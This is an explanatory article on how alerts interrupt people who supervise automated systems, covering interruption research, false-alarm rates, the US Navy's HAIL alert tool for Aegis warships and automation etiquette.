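# Interrupting people who supervise autonomous systems: silent alerts, etiquette and pop-up warnings

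## What an alert does to the person who receives it

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person monitors it, directs it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight. Operators of power plants and drones also work this way, as do, more recently, programmers who hand work to AI coding agents. The machine seldom needs the person's full attention, and most supervisors have other things to do, so designers give the machine a way to call the person back. An alert is any signal meant to direct a person's attention to a condition, such as a buzzer, a flashing border, a dialogue box or a line in a log.

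People must notice an alert to deal with the condition behind it, but noticing it takes their attention from what they were doing, sometimes for no good reason. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have examined this conflict since automation began to spread in cockpits. Psychologists started studying interruption much earlier. In 1927, Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people recall the details of interrupted tasks better than those of uninterrupted ones. Automation etiquette, a later idea, covers the conventions of timing, relevance and manner that people expect a machine to follow when it communicates with them.

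McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, illustrated supervisory control with an everyday example that was imaginary at the time. A person riding in a car supervises its robotic driver while talking with a passenger. Whenever the robot needs something from the supervisor, it has to interrupt the conversation. The supervisor could avoid these interruptions by constantly watching the road and the robot, but would then gain little from handing over the driving.

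McFarlane and Latorella (2002) point out in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* that people are poor at watching many channels at once for long. They also argue that delegation makes interruption unavoidable, because a software agent working in the background cannot communicate with its user without first interrupting something else the user is doing. At a US Navy laboratory in the mid-1990s, researchers added useful decision aids one after another to an experimental command system, and each aid became another source of interruption. One advised on the air defence of an aircraft carrier, another worked out relationships among groups of observed objects, and a third recognised standard enemy attack patterns and alerted the user.

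### Loud and quiet alerts

"Loud" and "quiet" are imprecise words for alerts because they combine four choices that a designer can make separately: how strongly the signal draws attention (its salience), when it arrives in relation to other work, whether the person must respond before carrying on, and how much information it gives about the condition that triggered it. That information can range from the bare fact that something has happened to a full account with a recommended action.

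Three alert designs are common. A pop-up warning covers or halts current work until the person responds. A silent alert appears on a screen or in a log without sound, and the person can open it when ready. A peripheral cue is a light, movement, sound or vibration that a person can notice without leaving the current task.

| Design | Salience | Timing | Forced response | Information conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
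| Pop-up warning | High | Usually at once | Yes | Often a full message with options |
| Silent alert | Low | When the person opens it | No | Little at first; any amount once open |
| Peripheral cue | Low to moderate | At once, or continuously | No | Usually little, such as a direction or a degree of urgency |

Many signals fall outside these three. A fire bell is very salient and conveys one fact, yet a person who hears it can still save a document before leaving the building. Microsoft's software assistant of the late 1990s forced users to respond to something trivial. Altmann and Trafton recall in *Task Interruption* (2004) that when Word detected what might be the beginning of a letter, it froze the keyboard until the user answered whether they wanted help.

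Obermayer and Nugent's *Human-Computer Interaction for Alert Warning and Attention Allocation Systems* (2000) proposes five levels of alert for the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a US Navy research console. The least intrusive is a silent icon on a window tab, which stays filled until the operator has read the message behind it. The second is a low-urgency sound, perhaps with a few spoken words. At the third level, the border of a screen may flash, which captures the operator's full attention but leaves the operator free to respond later. The fourth calls for a response soon and only partly interrupts other work. At the fifth, a window opens in the centre of the screen with a high-urgency sound, and the operator must deal with it before doing anything else. Obermayer and Nugent would use the icon alone for equipment that keeps switching between working and not working, so that the operator can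 check its state without being interrupted at every change. They had not yet used or tested the prototypes extensively.

Two older experiments that McFarlane and Latorella review show why it helps to consider the choices separately. Storch found in 1992 that on-screen messages disrupted people doing data entry more than telephone calls or visitors did. The calls had no measurable distracting effect, although a ringing telephone is ordinarily the louder signal. A plausible explanation is that the on-screen messages forced people to stop at once, whereas they could let the telephone ring a few times while they finished a thought. But the conditions also differed in other ways.

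An alert that conveys too little can take more attention than a brief interruption that conveys enough. In 1995 Katz compared two ways of announcing a second caller to someone already on the telephone. One beeped and then cut into the conversation for 1.1 seconds with the new caller's details. The other only beeped, and the user had to press a button to hear who was calling. Although the button gave people more control, three times as many preferred the automatic announcement. Users found the button version much more disruptive, because getting the information could mean excusing themselves from the conversation.

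### From noticing to resuming

Kara Latorella, a human-factors engineer at NASA, divided the handling of an interruption into four stages. The person detects the signal, interprets it, integrates the new task with the work already under way, and resumes that work. Depending on how far the person gets and how, one of five responses follows:

- Oblivious dismissal: the person does not detect the signal, and nothing happens.
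- Unintentional dismissal: the person detects it but does not grasp what it means, and nothing happens.
- Intentional dismissal: the person understands it and decides not to act.
- Preemptive integration: the person drops the current task at once and completes the new one before going back.
- Intentional integration: the person considers both tasks together and works out where the new one fits.

Sarter, in *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference* (2005), counts the first two dismissals and preemptive integration as breakdowns, and the other two responses as desirable. This complicates measuring whether an alert works. All three kinds of dismissal look the same in a log of responses, though one of them may be sound judgement. An experimenter who scores only speed will give the highest scores to people who abandon their work without thinking, which is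 what a pop-up encourages.

The remedy also depends on how people respond to the alert. A designer can make a signal more noticeable if people miss it. If they notice it but misread it, making it more noticeable will not help, and its meaning needs to be clearer. McFarlane and Latorella recommend showing an interruption's priority and providing a way to put it on hold when people may reasonably dismiss it. For people whom an alert has pulled away abruptly, they recommend reminders of the earlier task.

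Latorella also named four effects, one for each step at which an interruption can do harm. Diversion is turning attention, and perhaps the eyes, towards the signal. Distraction is the brief effort of interpreting it. Disturbance comes from deciding what to do and doing or scheduling it. Disruption is the damage that carries over into later work. She measured these effects with airline pilots in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747, where air traffic control instructions interrupted cockpit procedures during descent and approach. Procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when interrupted. Interrupted pilots also failed to tune the radio to the tower's frequency about 14% more often, which could make them miss an urgent instruction.

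Accounts of the same research differ on whether an interruption should use a different sense from the task it interrupts. Sarter cites the research as confirming that two tasks interfere less when one is visual and the other auditory. McFarlane and Latorella report that performance during interruptions was best overall when both the task and the interruption were visual, and that spoken interruptions of listening tasks produced the most errors in the procedures. Latorella ran the experiment, so McFarlane and Latorella's account deserves more weight.

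A failure at the last stage can be fatal even when the person has handled the interruption correctly. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning of possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew dealt with the controller but never returned to the checklist. They took off in a working aircraft with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the resulting trouble for windshear, and crashed.

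### The cost of going back

Resumption lag is the time between finishing an interruption and resuming the earlier task. Altmann and Trafton measured it with 96 students playing a game in which they planned missions for simulated tanks and had to keep a lot in mind. Each student played three 20-minute blocks with ten interruptions in each. Each interruption replaced the game for 30 to 45 seconds with a radar display, on which the student classified objects as friendly or hostile. Students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first mouse click after returning to the game, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks in ordinary play. The extra 1.9 seconds would matter little at a desk, but a car at 110 kilometres an hour covers nearly 60 metres in that time.

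Altmann and Trafton explain the lag with an account they call memory for goals. A goal here is an intention to do something, such as fuelling the second tank, and it sits in memory with a certain level of activation. Whichever goal is most active governs what the person does next. Activation rises each time the person brings the goal to mind and decays in between. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simplified formula that works over a few tens of seconds:

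activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since the goal was formed. In an invented example, a supervisor forms a goal and retrieves it four times in four seconds, which gives it an activation of ln(4/√4), or 0.69. An alert then interrupts the supervisor for 32 seconds, during which they retrieve the new task's goal eight times. By the end, the old goal's activation has fallen to ln(4/√36), or −0.41, while the new goal's is ln(8/√32), or 0.35. The new goal is still stronger even though the interrupting task is over, so the supervisor has trouble remembering what came next in the old one.

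Rehearsal and cues in the surroundings can close the gap. If the supervisor has eight seconds' warning and uses it to bring the old goal to mind four more times, the goal's activation ends at 0.19 instead of −0.41. A cue, such as a half-filled form, adds activation to any goal the person has linked with it. In the theory, the cue is necessary because rehearsal slows the decay but doesn't stop it.

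Trafton and colleagues gave eight employees of a Navy laboratory an eight-second warning before each interruption and nine others no warning. Those who were warned talked more about where they were in the task and what they would do next, and they resumed it faster. The others partly caught up with practice, so people do adapt to abrupt interruptions.

It is much less clear how long the warning has to be. Altmann and Trafton varied it from two to eight seconds and either left the game visible during that time or blanked the screen. Students who could see the game resumed it faster only when the warning lasted eight seconds, and marginally faster when it lasted six. Even then, the difference seems to have arisen because students with the blank screen became slower, while those who could see the game got no faster. In contrast, Andrews, Ratwani and Trafton found in *The Effect of Alert Type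 to an Interruption on Primary Task Resumption* that a warning of a second and a half removed the delay altogether. Their 44 students filled orders for ships on a screen, and the warning was a tone, a flashing screen or a flashing cartoon face. The face drew people's eyes away from the places they would need afterwards, but all three kinds worked equally well. The interruption consisted of three easy sums in 15 seconds, which Andrews and colleagues suggest may be why it disrupted the students so little.

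*Task Interruptions* (2008), a review by Trafton and Monk, explains that the memory-for-goals theory implies longer interruptions are more disruptive, because the old goal has longer to decay. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma apply a rival theory, long-term working memory, which holds that people can store well-understood material so securely that an interruption barely affects it, provided they have a few seconds to take it in. In one of their experiments, people remembered a text as well after interruptions as without them when they read its sentences at a comfortable pace, but not when the experimenters hurried them. On either theory, the moments just before an interruption are worth protecting, and an immediate pop-up removes them.

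Being interrupted is not always harmful. Speier and colleagues found in 1997 that interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks, apparently because people with capacity to spare had let their minds wander, and worsened decisions on complex ones. In most of the laboratory games, nothing changed while the player was interrupted, but a drone keeps flying while its supervisor deals with an alert. Sasangohar, Scott and Donmez (2013) observe in *Interruption Management and Recovery in Time-critical Supervisory-level Tasks* that tools for recovering from interruptions are often designed as if the earlier task had stayed as it was. A returning supervisor has to remember the goal and also find out what has changed, and people are bad at spotting changes after even a flicker of the screen.

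### Four ways to time an interruption

If the moments around an interruption matter so much, it also matters who chooses them. McFarlane distinguishes four methods of choosing when to interrupt and illustrates them with a person who navigates a drone while eight software agents search a wider stream of information for anything that could affect the drone's mission.

With immediate interruption, an agent interrupts as soon as it has something to report, and the operator must stop navigating and deal with it. With negotiated interruption, the agent announces that it has something to report, and the operator chooses when, or whether, to take it. With mediated interruption, a go-between such as a handheld digital assistant determines when and how the agent can interrupt. With scheduled interruption, agents report only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

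Each method has a drawback. Immediate interruption leaves the operator no time to prepare for resuming the interrupted task. Negotiation requires the operator to make a small decision at every announcement, and the operator may put off the interruption too long. A schedule turns interruptions into planned work, but with a 15-minute cycle, a report that arrives at a random moment waits seven and a half minutes on average and can wait up to fifteen.

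Having a mediator handle interruptions can work very well when the mediator understands the job. McFarlane and Latorella give the example of the White House Communications Agency, which announced presidents at public speeches. Aides would crowd round the announcer with last-minute changes to the list of dignitaries, so the agency stationed a second person between them to take the changes and pass them on in an orderly way. Mediation is harder with software, because the person must now supervise the mediator, and a bad one can be more disruptive than the messages it holds back.

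Intuition is a poor guide to choosing an interruption method. McFarlane noted that people gave surprisingly different answers in the case of the robotic driver, even though mistakes in driving matter more than mistakes in conversation, which seems to favour immediate interruption. Yet in his own experiment the method made large differences to performance. Sasangohar and colleagues caution that any scheme that waits for a better moment suits static work, such as editing a document, better than work in a command centre, where the interruption may contain information the next decision depends on and there are few natural breaks to wait for.

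### When most alerts are false

The alerts discussed so far were about real problems. But alerts are often false alarms, with no real problem behind them, and this is due more to the rarity of faults than to bad engineering. Suppose a monitoring system checks a machine repeatedly, and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The system detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

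In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, of which the system catches 99. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 99,900 checks without a fault, which adds 999 alerts. The operator therefore receives 1,098 alerts, and about 9% of them point to a real problem. This percentage is called the positive predictive value.

Better detection hardly changes this. A system that caught every fault would still have a positive predictive value of 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, since at a rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, half of all alerts would be real. Half of the original system's alerts would also be real if 1 check in 100 involved a fault. Designers who test an alert on a sample with many faults can therefore overestimate how well it will perform in service.

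Even when only 9% of alerts point to a real fault, checking every one is worthwhile if leaving a fault unattended is more than about eleven times as bad as checking an alert. But the operator makes ten wasted trips for each useful one, and those trips take time from other work.

The absence of an alert is also informative. In the same 100,000 checks, the system stays silent 98,902 times and is wrong in one of those cases. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert when it comes, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when none comes. For example, a light aircraft may have a warning lamp for ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who acts as soon as the lamp comes on is complying, and one who doesn't check the engine instruments while it stays dark is relying on it.

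False alarms most directly affect compliance. A pilot who has repeatedly found no ice has reason to respond more slowly, or to look for other evidence first. Misses, meaning real problems with no alert, affect reliance. A pilot who has once found ice with the lamp dark will go back to watching the instruments. With the system in the example, people would learn to comply half-heartedly and rely almost completely. In practice the two effects may overlap, since someone who switches off an irritating system can no longer comply with it or rely on it.

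Designers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by moving the alert threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% of fault-free checks but lets detection fall to 90%. Alerts are now real 47% of the time, which gives the operator a better reason to comply with them. But the system now misses ten faults instead of one in every 100,000 checks, so the operator has less reason to rely on the absence of an alert.

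People do not follow this arithmetic closely. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students judged a visual signal with the help of an indicator that was either on or off. They partly adjusted to how valid the indicator was, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. These warnings were hardest to ignore when the indicator was integrated with the signal. Over longer periods, people respond less to a repeated signal, which psychologists call habituation. In hospitals, the effect on staff of hearing many alarms that need no action is known as alarm fatigue.

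### Judging an alert before turning to it

David Woods, a researcher in cognitive engineering, argued in 1995 that ordinary alarms put people in a paradoxical position. An alarm that signals only that something has happened obliges a person to stop work and gather more information before they can judge whether stopping was worthwhile. If ten alerts in eleven are false, the person stops work unnecessarily ten times for each real fault.

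Woods approached alarms as a form of directed attention, in which one party steers another's attention using something both can perceive. Colleagues in a control room do this constantly, and one can usually tell from the other's tone of voice or glance whether they want an answer now or are only passing something on. Sarter summarises three conditions that Woods set for a machine's signals to allow the same kind of judgement. People must be able to pick up the signal in parallel with their current work. The signal must convey something about the significance and meaning of the interruption. People must also be able to evaluate it without focal attention, the concentrated kind that reading a message takes. Sarter calls this preattentive reference.

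In Latorella's terms, Woods wanted people to complete detection and much of interpretation before leaving their current task, so that they could dismiss the interruption or deliberately fit it in. A likelihood alarm, which Sorkin and colleagues proposed in 1988, partly meets this aim. It indicates whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, rather than giving a single on-or-off signal. Sarter reports that under a high workload, likelihood alarms helped operators make better decisions than conventional alarms did about whether and when to interrupt their task. They also reduce the base-rate problem, because the many doubtful alerts no longer look and sound like the few reliable ones.

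Woods also held that people given subtle, continuous information about background tasks would switch their own attention better than a computer could do it for them. Simulator research by Wickens and others lends this some support, since experienced pilots kept track of their own workload and, as it rose, gave a larger share of their time to the most important tasks. But Noy found in 1989 that extra displays for navigation-like tasks made people drive worse in a simulator, and a busy person may never detect a signal faint enough to leave current work undisturbed. Woods's conditions are therefore hard to meet, and ten years after he set them out, Sarter could point to few designs that researchers had developed or tested to meet them.

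## The alert queue on US Navy Aegis warships

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. It links a ship's radar to its weapons, and 30 to 35 sailors run it from the Combat Information Center. One of them, the Identification Supervisor, decides whether each aircraft or vessel on the radar is friendly, hostile or neutral, and updates those decisions as new information arrives. There can be hundreds of these contacts at a time, each with its own record, called a track.

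Other parts of Aegis send the supervisor a steady stream of messages and urgent tasks through an alert tool, which McFarlane and Latorella compare to an email program that is always open. The supervisor needs the information in the alerts to identify contacts, but handling them takes time away from that work.

### One buzzer and one button

In the version of Aegis that McFarlane and Latorella describe, an operator handled an alert like this:

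1. A buzzer sounded.
2. The alert window showed the three waiting alerts with the highest priority. Any others stayed out of sight.
3. The operator pressed a button labelled Review Alerts, which always opened the alert at the top of the queue.
4. Only then did anything from the alert appear on the tactical display, the map on which the operator follows contacts.
5. The operator acknowledged the alert or carried out the task it called for, and then had to find their own way back to what they had been doing.

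The button opened the alert at the top of the queue, which was not always the one that had set off the buzzer. Operators could choose when to press the button but not which alert it would open. The buzzer signalled only that an alert had arrived, the kind of alarm Woods had criticised. Drawing on discussions with operators, McFarlane and Berger add in *The HSI Implications of a New Naval Combat System Alerting Technology* that errors could put meaningless alerts into the queue, where they buried the important ones.

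The volume of alerts made this worse. The US armed forces held a yearly war game to work out how to prevent friendly-fire accidents, and in the 1996 exercise Identification Supervisors received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About 90% of alerts were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds each to review and acknowledge. The rest called for action and took 30 to 60 seconds. At that rate ten alerts arrive every 115 seconds, nine of them informational:

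| Time spent on ten alerts | Fastest | Midpoint | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine informational alerts | 45 s | 67.5 s | 90 s |
| One action alert | 30 s | 45 s | 60 s |
| Total | 75 s | 112.5 s | 150 s |
| Share of the 115 seconds available | 65% | 98% | 130% |

At the midpoints, alerts alone take up nearly all of the operator's time. At the slow end they take more time than there is.

A load of 98% might seem just manageable, but alerts do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the operator handles them in order, doing nothing else, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator opens an alert:

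wait = *λ* × *E*(*S*²) / 2(1 − *ρ*)

Here *λ* is the number of alerts per second, *E*(*S*²) is the average of the squared handling times, and *ρ* is the load. The fastest handling times give an average wait of 14 seconds. With the midpoint times, the average wait grows over many hours towards a limit of more than eight minutes, because there is almost no spare time to clear a backlog. With the slowest times, it grows without limit.

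These figures are rough. McFarlane and Latorella do not explain how they obtained the handling times, and McFarlane and Berger report that the alert rate for this job fell after 1996, although the total work that alerts created went up. McFarlane and Latorella also saw a risk that operators under great stress would stop using the alert tool, which would deprive the ship's decision-makers of information they need.

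Informational alerts account for 60% of the handling time in every column of the table, even though the operator only has to read and acknowledge them. A designer could therefore reduce the operator's workload considerably by moving them elsewhere. The alternative is to leave the alerts as they are and change when they interrupt.

### The falling diplomats

McFarlane tested the effect of timing at the Naval Research Laboratory, with the Identification Supervisor's job in mind. He wanted a task made up of many small, urgent, overlapping activities, with unrelated interruptions added.

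Thirty-six volunteers took part, half of them women. Most were students, and the median age was 21. They played a game adapted from Nintendo's *Fire*, in which diplomats jump from an overrun embassy and the player moves two Marines with a stretcher to catch them. Each diplomat has to bounce on the stretcher at three places, and dies if the player misses any bounce. The third bounce comes 13.7 seconds after the jump. Each trial lasts four and a half minutes and has 59 diplomats, so a player who keeps catching them has about three in the air at a time.

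The interruptions were matching problems. A coloured shape appeared above two others, and the player was told to choose the one that matched it by colour or by shape. Each trial had 80 problems, or one every 3.4 seconds on average. While a problem was on the screen, it hid the game completely, but the diplomats kept falling.

McFarlane wrote a simple rule for each of the four ways to time an interruption:

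- Immediate: each problem replaced the game as soon as it arose.
- Negotiated: a blank problem flashed for 150 milliseconds and the game came back. The player could then bring up the waiting problems, or hide them again, at any time by pressing a key.
- Mediated: the software held problems back without notice while the game looked busy. With at most one diplomat on the screen, it showed a problem at once. With two diplomats it waited until more than two problems had built up, with three until there were more than four, and with four or more until there were more than six.
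- Scheduled: the software held every problem back without notice and showed whatever had built up every 25 seconds.

Players had to finish all the waiting problems before returning to the game, except under negotiation. Everyone practised for about an hour and then spent another hour on the trials that counted, using all four methods in one of six balanced orders. They also did each task on its own for comparison. On-screen messages reminded them that the two tasks were equally important.

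In his doctoral dissertation, *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane (1998) reported the averages for two trials with each method, which together contained 118 diplomats and 160 problems. The last column below shows how many of the 36 people liked each method best. One person did not give a usable answer.

| Method | Extra diplomats lost, compared with uninterrupted play | Problems answered wrongly | Problems not done | Average delay before a problem was finished | Switches between tasks | First choice |
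|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 32 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 s | 250 | 6 |
| Negotiated | 19 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 31.1 s | 110 | 17 |
| Mediated | 30 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 13.7 s | 88 | 7 |
| Scheduled | 41 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 20.3 s | 40 | 5 |

Players saved the most diplomats when they could negotiate interruptions, and finished the matching problems soonest when the problems interrupted them immediately. Immediate interruption also produced the most wrong answers. Players who could negotiate gave fewer wrong answers but also attempted fewer problems, and the difference in error rate per problem attempted between the two methods was not statistically significant. McFarlane concluded that players who could delay the problems were procrastinating and did not use the extra time to answer more carefully.

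### Why control helped, and what it cost

Negotiation worked well because players could fit the problems into gaps in the game. McFarlane noticed that some players predicted a gap, left the stretcher where the next diplomat would land, did one problem and returned in time. Others kept playing until the screen was almost clear and then worked through the whole queue while new diplomats fell out of sight. He suspected that players in the first group could picture how the game was continuing while it was hidden, but he did not test this.

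The scheduled method needed the fewest switches but lost the most diplomats, so switching less often does not explain the result by itself. It lost the most because every 25 seconds it hid the game for about seven problems in a row, regardless of what was in the air. At the other extreme, immediate interruption made people switch about once every two seconds. It was the fastest method because the problems never had to wait for the game, and the average delay was about the same as when people did the problems without the game.

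The mediated method saved only slightly more diplomats than immediate interruption, and the difference was not significant. A feedback loop in the method's rule for timing interruptions may have been partly responsible. Diplomats fell unseen while the player was matching shapes, so the screen was often empty when the game came back. The software treated an empty screen as a sign of low workload and interrupted again. McFarlane suggested measuring workload by how often diplomats jumped instead of how many were in the air, though he did not think the loop had significantly affected the results.

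The delay under negotiation averaged 31 seconds but varied widely between people. One player averaged less than 5 seconds and another 109. Half of the players left at most three or four problems undone, while one left 52. When McFarlane ranked the methods separately for each person, negotiation was not reliably slower than the mediated or scheduled methods. If people can choose when to respond, some will be prompt and others very late, and a designer who looks only at the average could miss the late ones.

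McFarlane called negotiation the best method overall, except where small delays are critical. Whether it is best depends on how much each task is worth. People saved 12.7 more diplomats with negotiation than with immediate interruption, but gave 7.1 fewer correct answers. If a diplomat and a correct answer are worth the same, negotiation comes out ahead. Even if delay does no harm, the mediated method overtakes negotiation once a correct answer is worth about 1.3 diplomats, and immediate interruption overtakes it at about 1.8.

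Preferences also varied. Negotiation was the most popular method, but nine people ranked it third or last. People tended to play the game better, and to make fewer keying mistakes, with the methods they liked more. Their descriptions of their own skills before the experiment were almost useless for predicting performance, with only two of 945 correlations above 0.5. It would therefore make more sense to let operators try several methods and choose one than to assign a method based on a questionnaire.

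The method that players practised first also had a lasting effect. Those who started with negotiation saved more diplomats throughout the experiment, whichever method they were using, and those who started with immediate interruption saved the fewest. An hour of practice did not remove the difference. McFarlane thought that people who felt in control at the start had developed better strategies and kept to them. Each group had only six people, so the result needs confirming, but it suggests that crews should not learn a job on the most disruptive version of its software.

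The game differs from the warship in ways that limit how far its results apply. Its interruptions came more than three times as often as the alerts in the 1996 exercise, and they had nothing to do with the main task. They were also all equally urgent, and players had to take them in order of arrival, so the experiment tested only the freedom to choose when to be interrupted. An Identification Supervisor with a full queue may have more need to choose which alert to open. Delay can also be far more dangerous at sea, where an anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about nine kilometres in 31 seconds.

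### A queue the operator can search

McFarlane later moved to Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis. In 2002, with funding from the Office of Naval Research, he began turning his findings into a new alert tool called Human Alerting and Interruption Logistics (HAIL). The developers reviewed 20 years of Navy records of alert problems on Aegis, interviewed sailors, and completed eight rounds of redesign and testing.

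HAIL moved informational alerts about equipment status from the queue to a separate status board. If it had moved every informational alert, the queue would have taken up 39% of the operator's time at the midpoints, down from 98%. The actual reduction was probably smaller, because HAIL moved only the status alerts and operators still had to check the board.

Operators could now see the whole list of alerts that stayed in the queue and open any of them. The list gave enough detail to judge how important each alert was. When the operator moved the pointer over an entry, HAIL highlighted the matching track on the tactical display, showing where the contact was before the operator decided whether to deal with it. Five buttons for managing alerts replaced the single one.

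HAIL also helped operators resume their earlier work. When an operator marked an alert as completed, the tactical display returned to its previous settings, including the map scale. The restored display can remind operators what they were doing, but it cannot show what the contacts did during the interruption, which may be harder to reconstruct on a warship.

McFarlane and Berger describe HAIL as a form of negotiated interruption, which fits the way operators use the queue. The status board is closer to mediation, because the software sorts alerts by type before the operator sees them. Three volunteers in the diplomat game had suggested a similar combination, in which a mediator works by default and the player can overrule it.

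### What the test of HAIL found

The developers tested HAIL with 22 operators from Navy training centres in Norfolk and Dahlgren, Virginia. The operators had 14.5 years of experience on average. Technical problems made the data from two operators unusable. The remaining 20 each worked through two 35-minute scenarios set in the Arabian Gulf with about 250 tracks, using the existing alert window in one and HAIL in the other. Half started with HAIL. The real HAIL software ran inside a replica of the rest of the console. Each scenario included a stressful 15-minute period with a burst of one alert every second for 10 to 15 seconds.

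During the burst, operators opened alerts sooner with HAIL, as they should with a searchable queue. McFarlane and Berger do not report the size of the improvement or a statistical test of it.

They measured situation awareness with SAGAT, which pauses a simulation and asks the operator what is going on. Scores did not differ statistically between HAIL and the old window. In a questionnaire, though, the same operators rated their overall awareness as better with HAIL.

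There are several possible reasons for the mismatch. Twenty people may be too few to reveal a modest improvement. Operators may also have mistaken an easier job for a better understanding of events, or liked a new tool because colleagues in their own trade had helped to shape it. In their detailed ratings, they gave HAIL its largest advantages for recognising important alerts and bringing them up, while awareness of matters outside the alerts came near the bottom of the 25 items. HAIL may have helped with alerts but made little difference to awareness of the wider situation, which a test of general awareness would mostly measure.

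The result is still of some use to the Navy, because the test was partly a check on whether HAIL made anything worse. Sending fewer alerts to the queue could have left operators less well informed. There was no sign of this in the scores, although a test this small could have missed a modest loss.

The scenarios had a different mix of alerts from the 1996 exercise. About 70% called for action and 30% were informational, whereas in ordinary use about 90% were informational. The test therefore gave operators plenty of practice at choosing between important alerts but much less opportunity to benefit from the status board. Because most alerts on a ship are informational, HAIL might save more time there than it did in the test, but the crew would also depend more on it to sort alerts correctly.

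In June 2004 Lockheed Martin (2004) announced that HAIL improved sailors' ability to perform effectively during interruptions by 25 to 85 percent, and the Navy later repeated the figure. Neither said what the percentage measured, and McFarlane and Berger's account of the evaluation does not include it. It cannot refer to situation awareness, because they found no measurable difference there. Lockheed Martin also reported that all 14 participants at Norfolk, eight trainers and six serving sailors, said they would definitely use HAIL in real operations.

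That enthusiasm deserves some weight, because these people knew the old alert window well. But the test was not independent, since McFarlane had invented HAIL, led its development and co-written the account of its evaluation, and his employer stood to supply it to the fleet. A better test would have outside evaluators, a measure of performance chosen in advance and a realistic mix of alerts.

Lockheed Martin (2005) announced that the Navy had acquired HAIL for new Aegis ships and older ones due for an upgrade. Captain Pete Nardi, who managed surface ship combat systems for the Navy, said it would let crews keep the awareness they needed without overburdening them with noncritical data. The destroyer USS Truxtun was to receive it first, but in 2008 Lockheed Martin described its debut on another destroyer, the USS Sterett. Neither announcement covers how crews performed with it at sea.

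### How intrusive should an alert be?

HAIL separated equipment status from alerts that needed action, but many alerts fall in between. Canada's navy faced this problem with its map of ships in coastal waters, the Recognized Maritime Picture. The operators who maintain the map have other work to do, and there are too many ships for them to notice everything odd, such as a vessel that suddenly speeds up or is not heading for its declared port. Software could look for these anomalies in the background, but the navy needed a way to tell operators about them without harming their main work.

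Matthews, Bruyn Martin and colleagues (2009), in *A Non-Intrusive Alert System for Maritime Anomalies*, searched for research that would settle the matter but found no single paper that did, so they drew on general advice about alarms to produce four visual designs. Each had an indicator that an alert had arrived, some information about the alert, and a window for managing all active alerts. Seven naval experts reviewed the designs.

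The experts wanted higher-priority alerts to be more intrusive, and so harder to ignore. Obermayer and Nugent's five levels of alert had followed the same principle nine years earlier. This agreement is encouraging, but neither naval project had shown that operators perform better with such a scale. Matthews and colleagues collected opinions about designs, and recommended that later researchers test the alternatives in realistic conditions with a realistic number of alerts. They also called for basic research into what makes an alert intrusive and how this changes when alerts come more often.

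A graded scale also depends on software that ranks alerts correctly by urgency. If it gives a serious anomaly a low priority, the operator may see only a small icon and leave it for later. If it gives too many alerts a high priority, the strongest signals become common and operators have less reason to comply with them. HAIL and the Canadian designs both included a list of all active alerts, which lets the operator find one that the software has ranked too low, if there is time to look.

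## Good and bad etiquette in an engine-fault adviser

The naval designers focused on how hard each alert should be to ignore. People who work together follow unwritten rules about when to speak up, how much to say and when to leave a colleague alone, and they think less of someone who breaks them. Researchers on automation etiquette study whether operators judge machines by similar rules and work better with machines that follow them.

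### From conversation to cockpit aids

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because people assume others are trying to cooperate. They expect a speaker to say as much as the exchange needs and no more, to have grounds for it, to stay relevant, and to be clear. Listeners use these expectations to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. If a captain asks how the engines are and the engineer answers that the left one is fine, the captain will suspect a problem with the right one.

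People reason the same way about alerts. Operators tend to assume that a message is relevant and new, so they may look for a new problem when it only repeats old information. They also tend to take silence to mean that there is nothing to report, which Meyer called reliance.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose book on politeness appeared in 1987, explained it as a way of softening the impositions that people make on each other. Everyone wants to be free to act without interference and to have the approval of others. Brown and Levinson called these two wants negative and positive face. A request or an interruption threatens them, and the weight of the threat depends on three things:

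weight = *D* + *P* + *R*

Here *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how great an imposition their culture considers the act to be. The greater the threat, the more the speaker does to soften it, such as apologising or hinting instead of giving an order. The terms have no agreed units, so the formula can help to compare situations but does not measure them. Brown and Levinson also observed that people drop these courtesies when speed matters, as when someone sees a fire and shouts without giving offence.

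These theories are about people, but Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people apply some of the same rules to computers. Users rated a computer's performance higher when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer asked the same questions. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied having been polite. This finding does not show that people work better with a polite computer.

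Christopher Miller, who worked on cockpit aids, argued for designing machines with etiquette in mind. He recalls in a later chapter that he first did so in 2000, because too many adaptive systems behaved like small children, interrupting people to show off what they could do long after this had stopped being useful. His own project, an aid for helicopter pilots called the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, had offered help far more readily than the pilots thought necessary.

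On the same project, Miller noticed that pilots spent nearly a third of their time discussing their intentions and plans. His team added a simple interface that showed what the aid was about to do and let the crew give it instructions. Performance seems to have improved, and pilots' acceptance of the aid rose by more. The interface gave the crew information they expected from anyone in that role, without any pleasantries.

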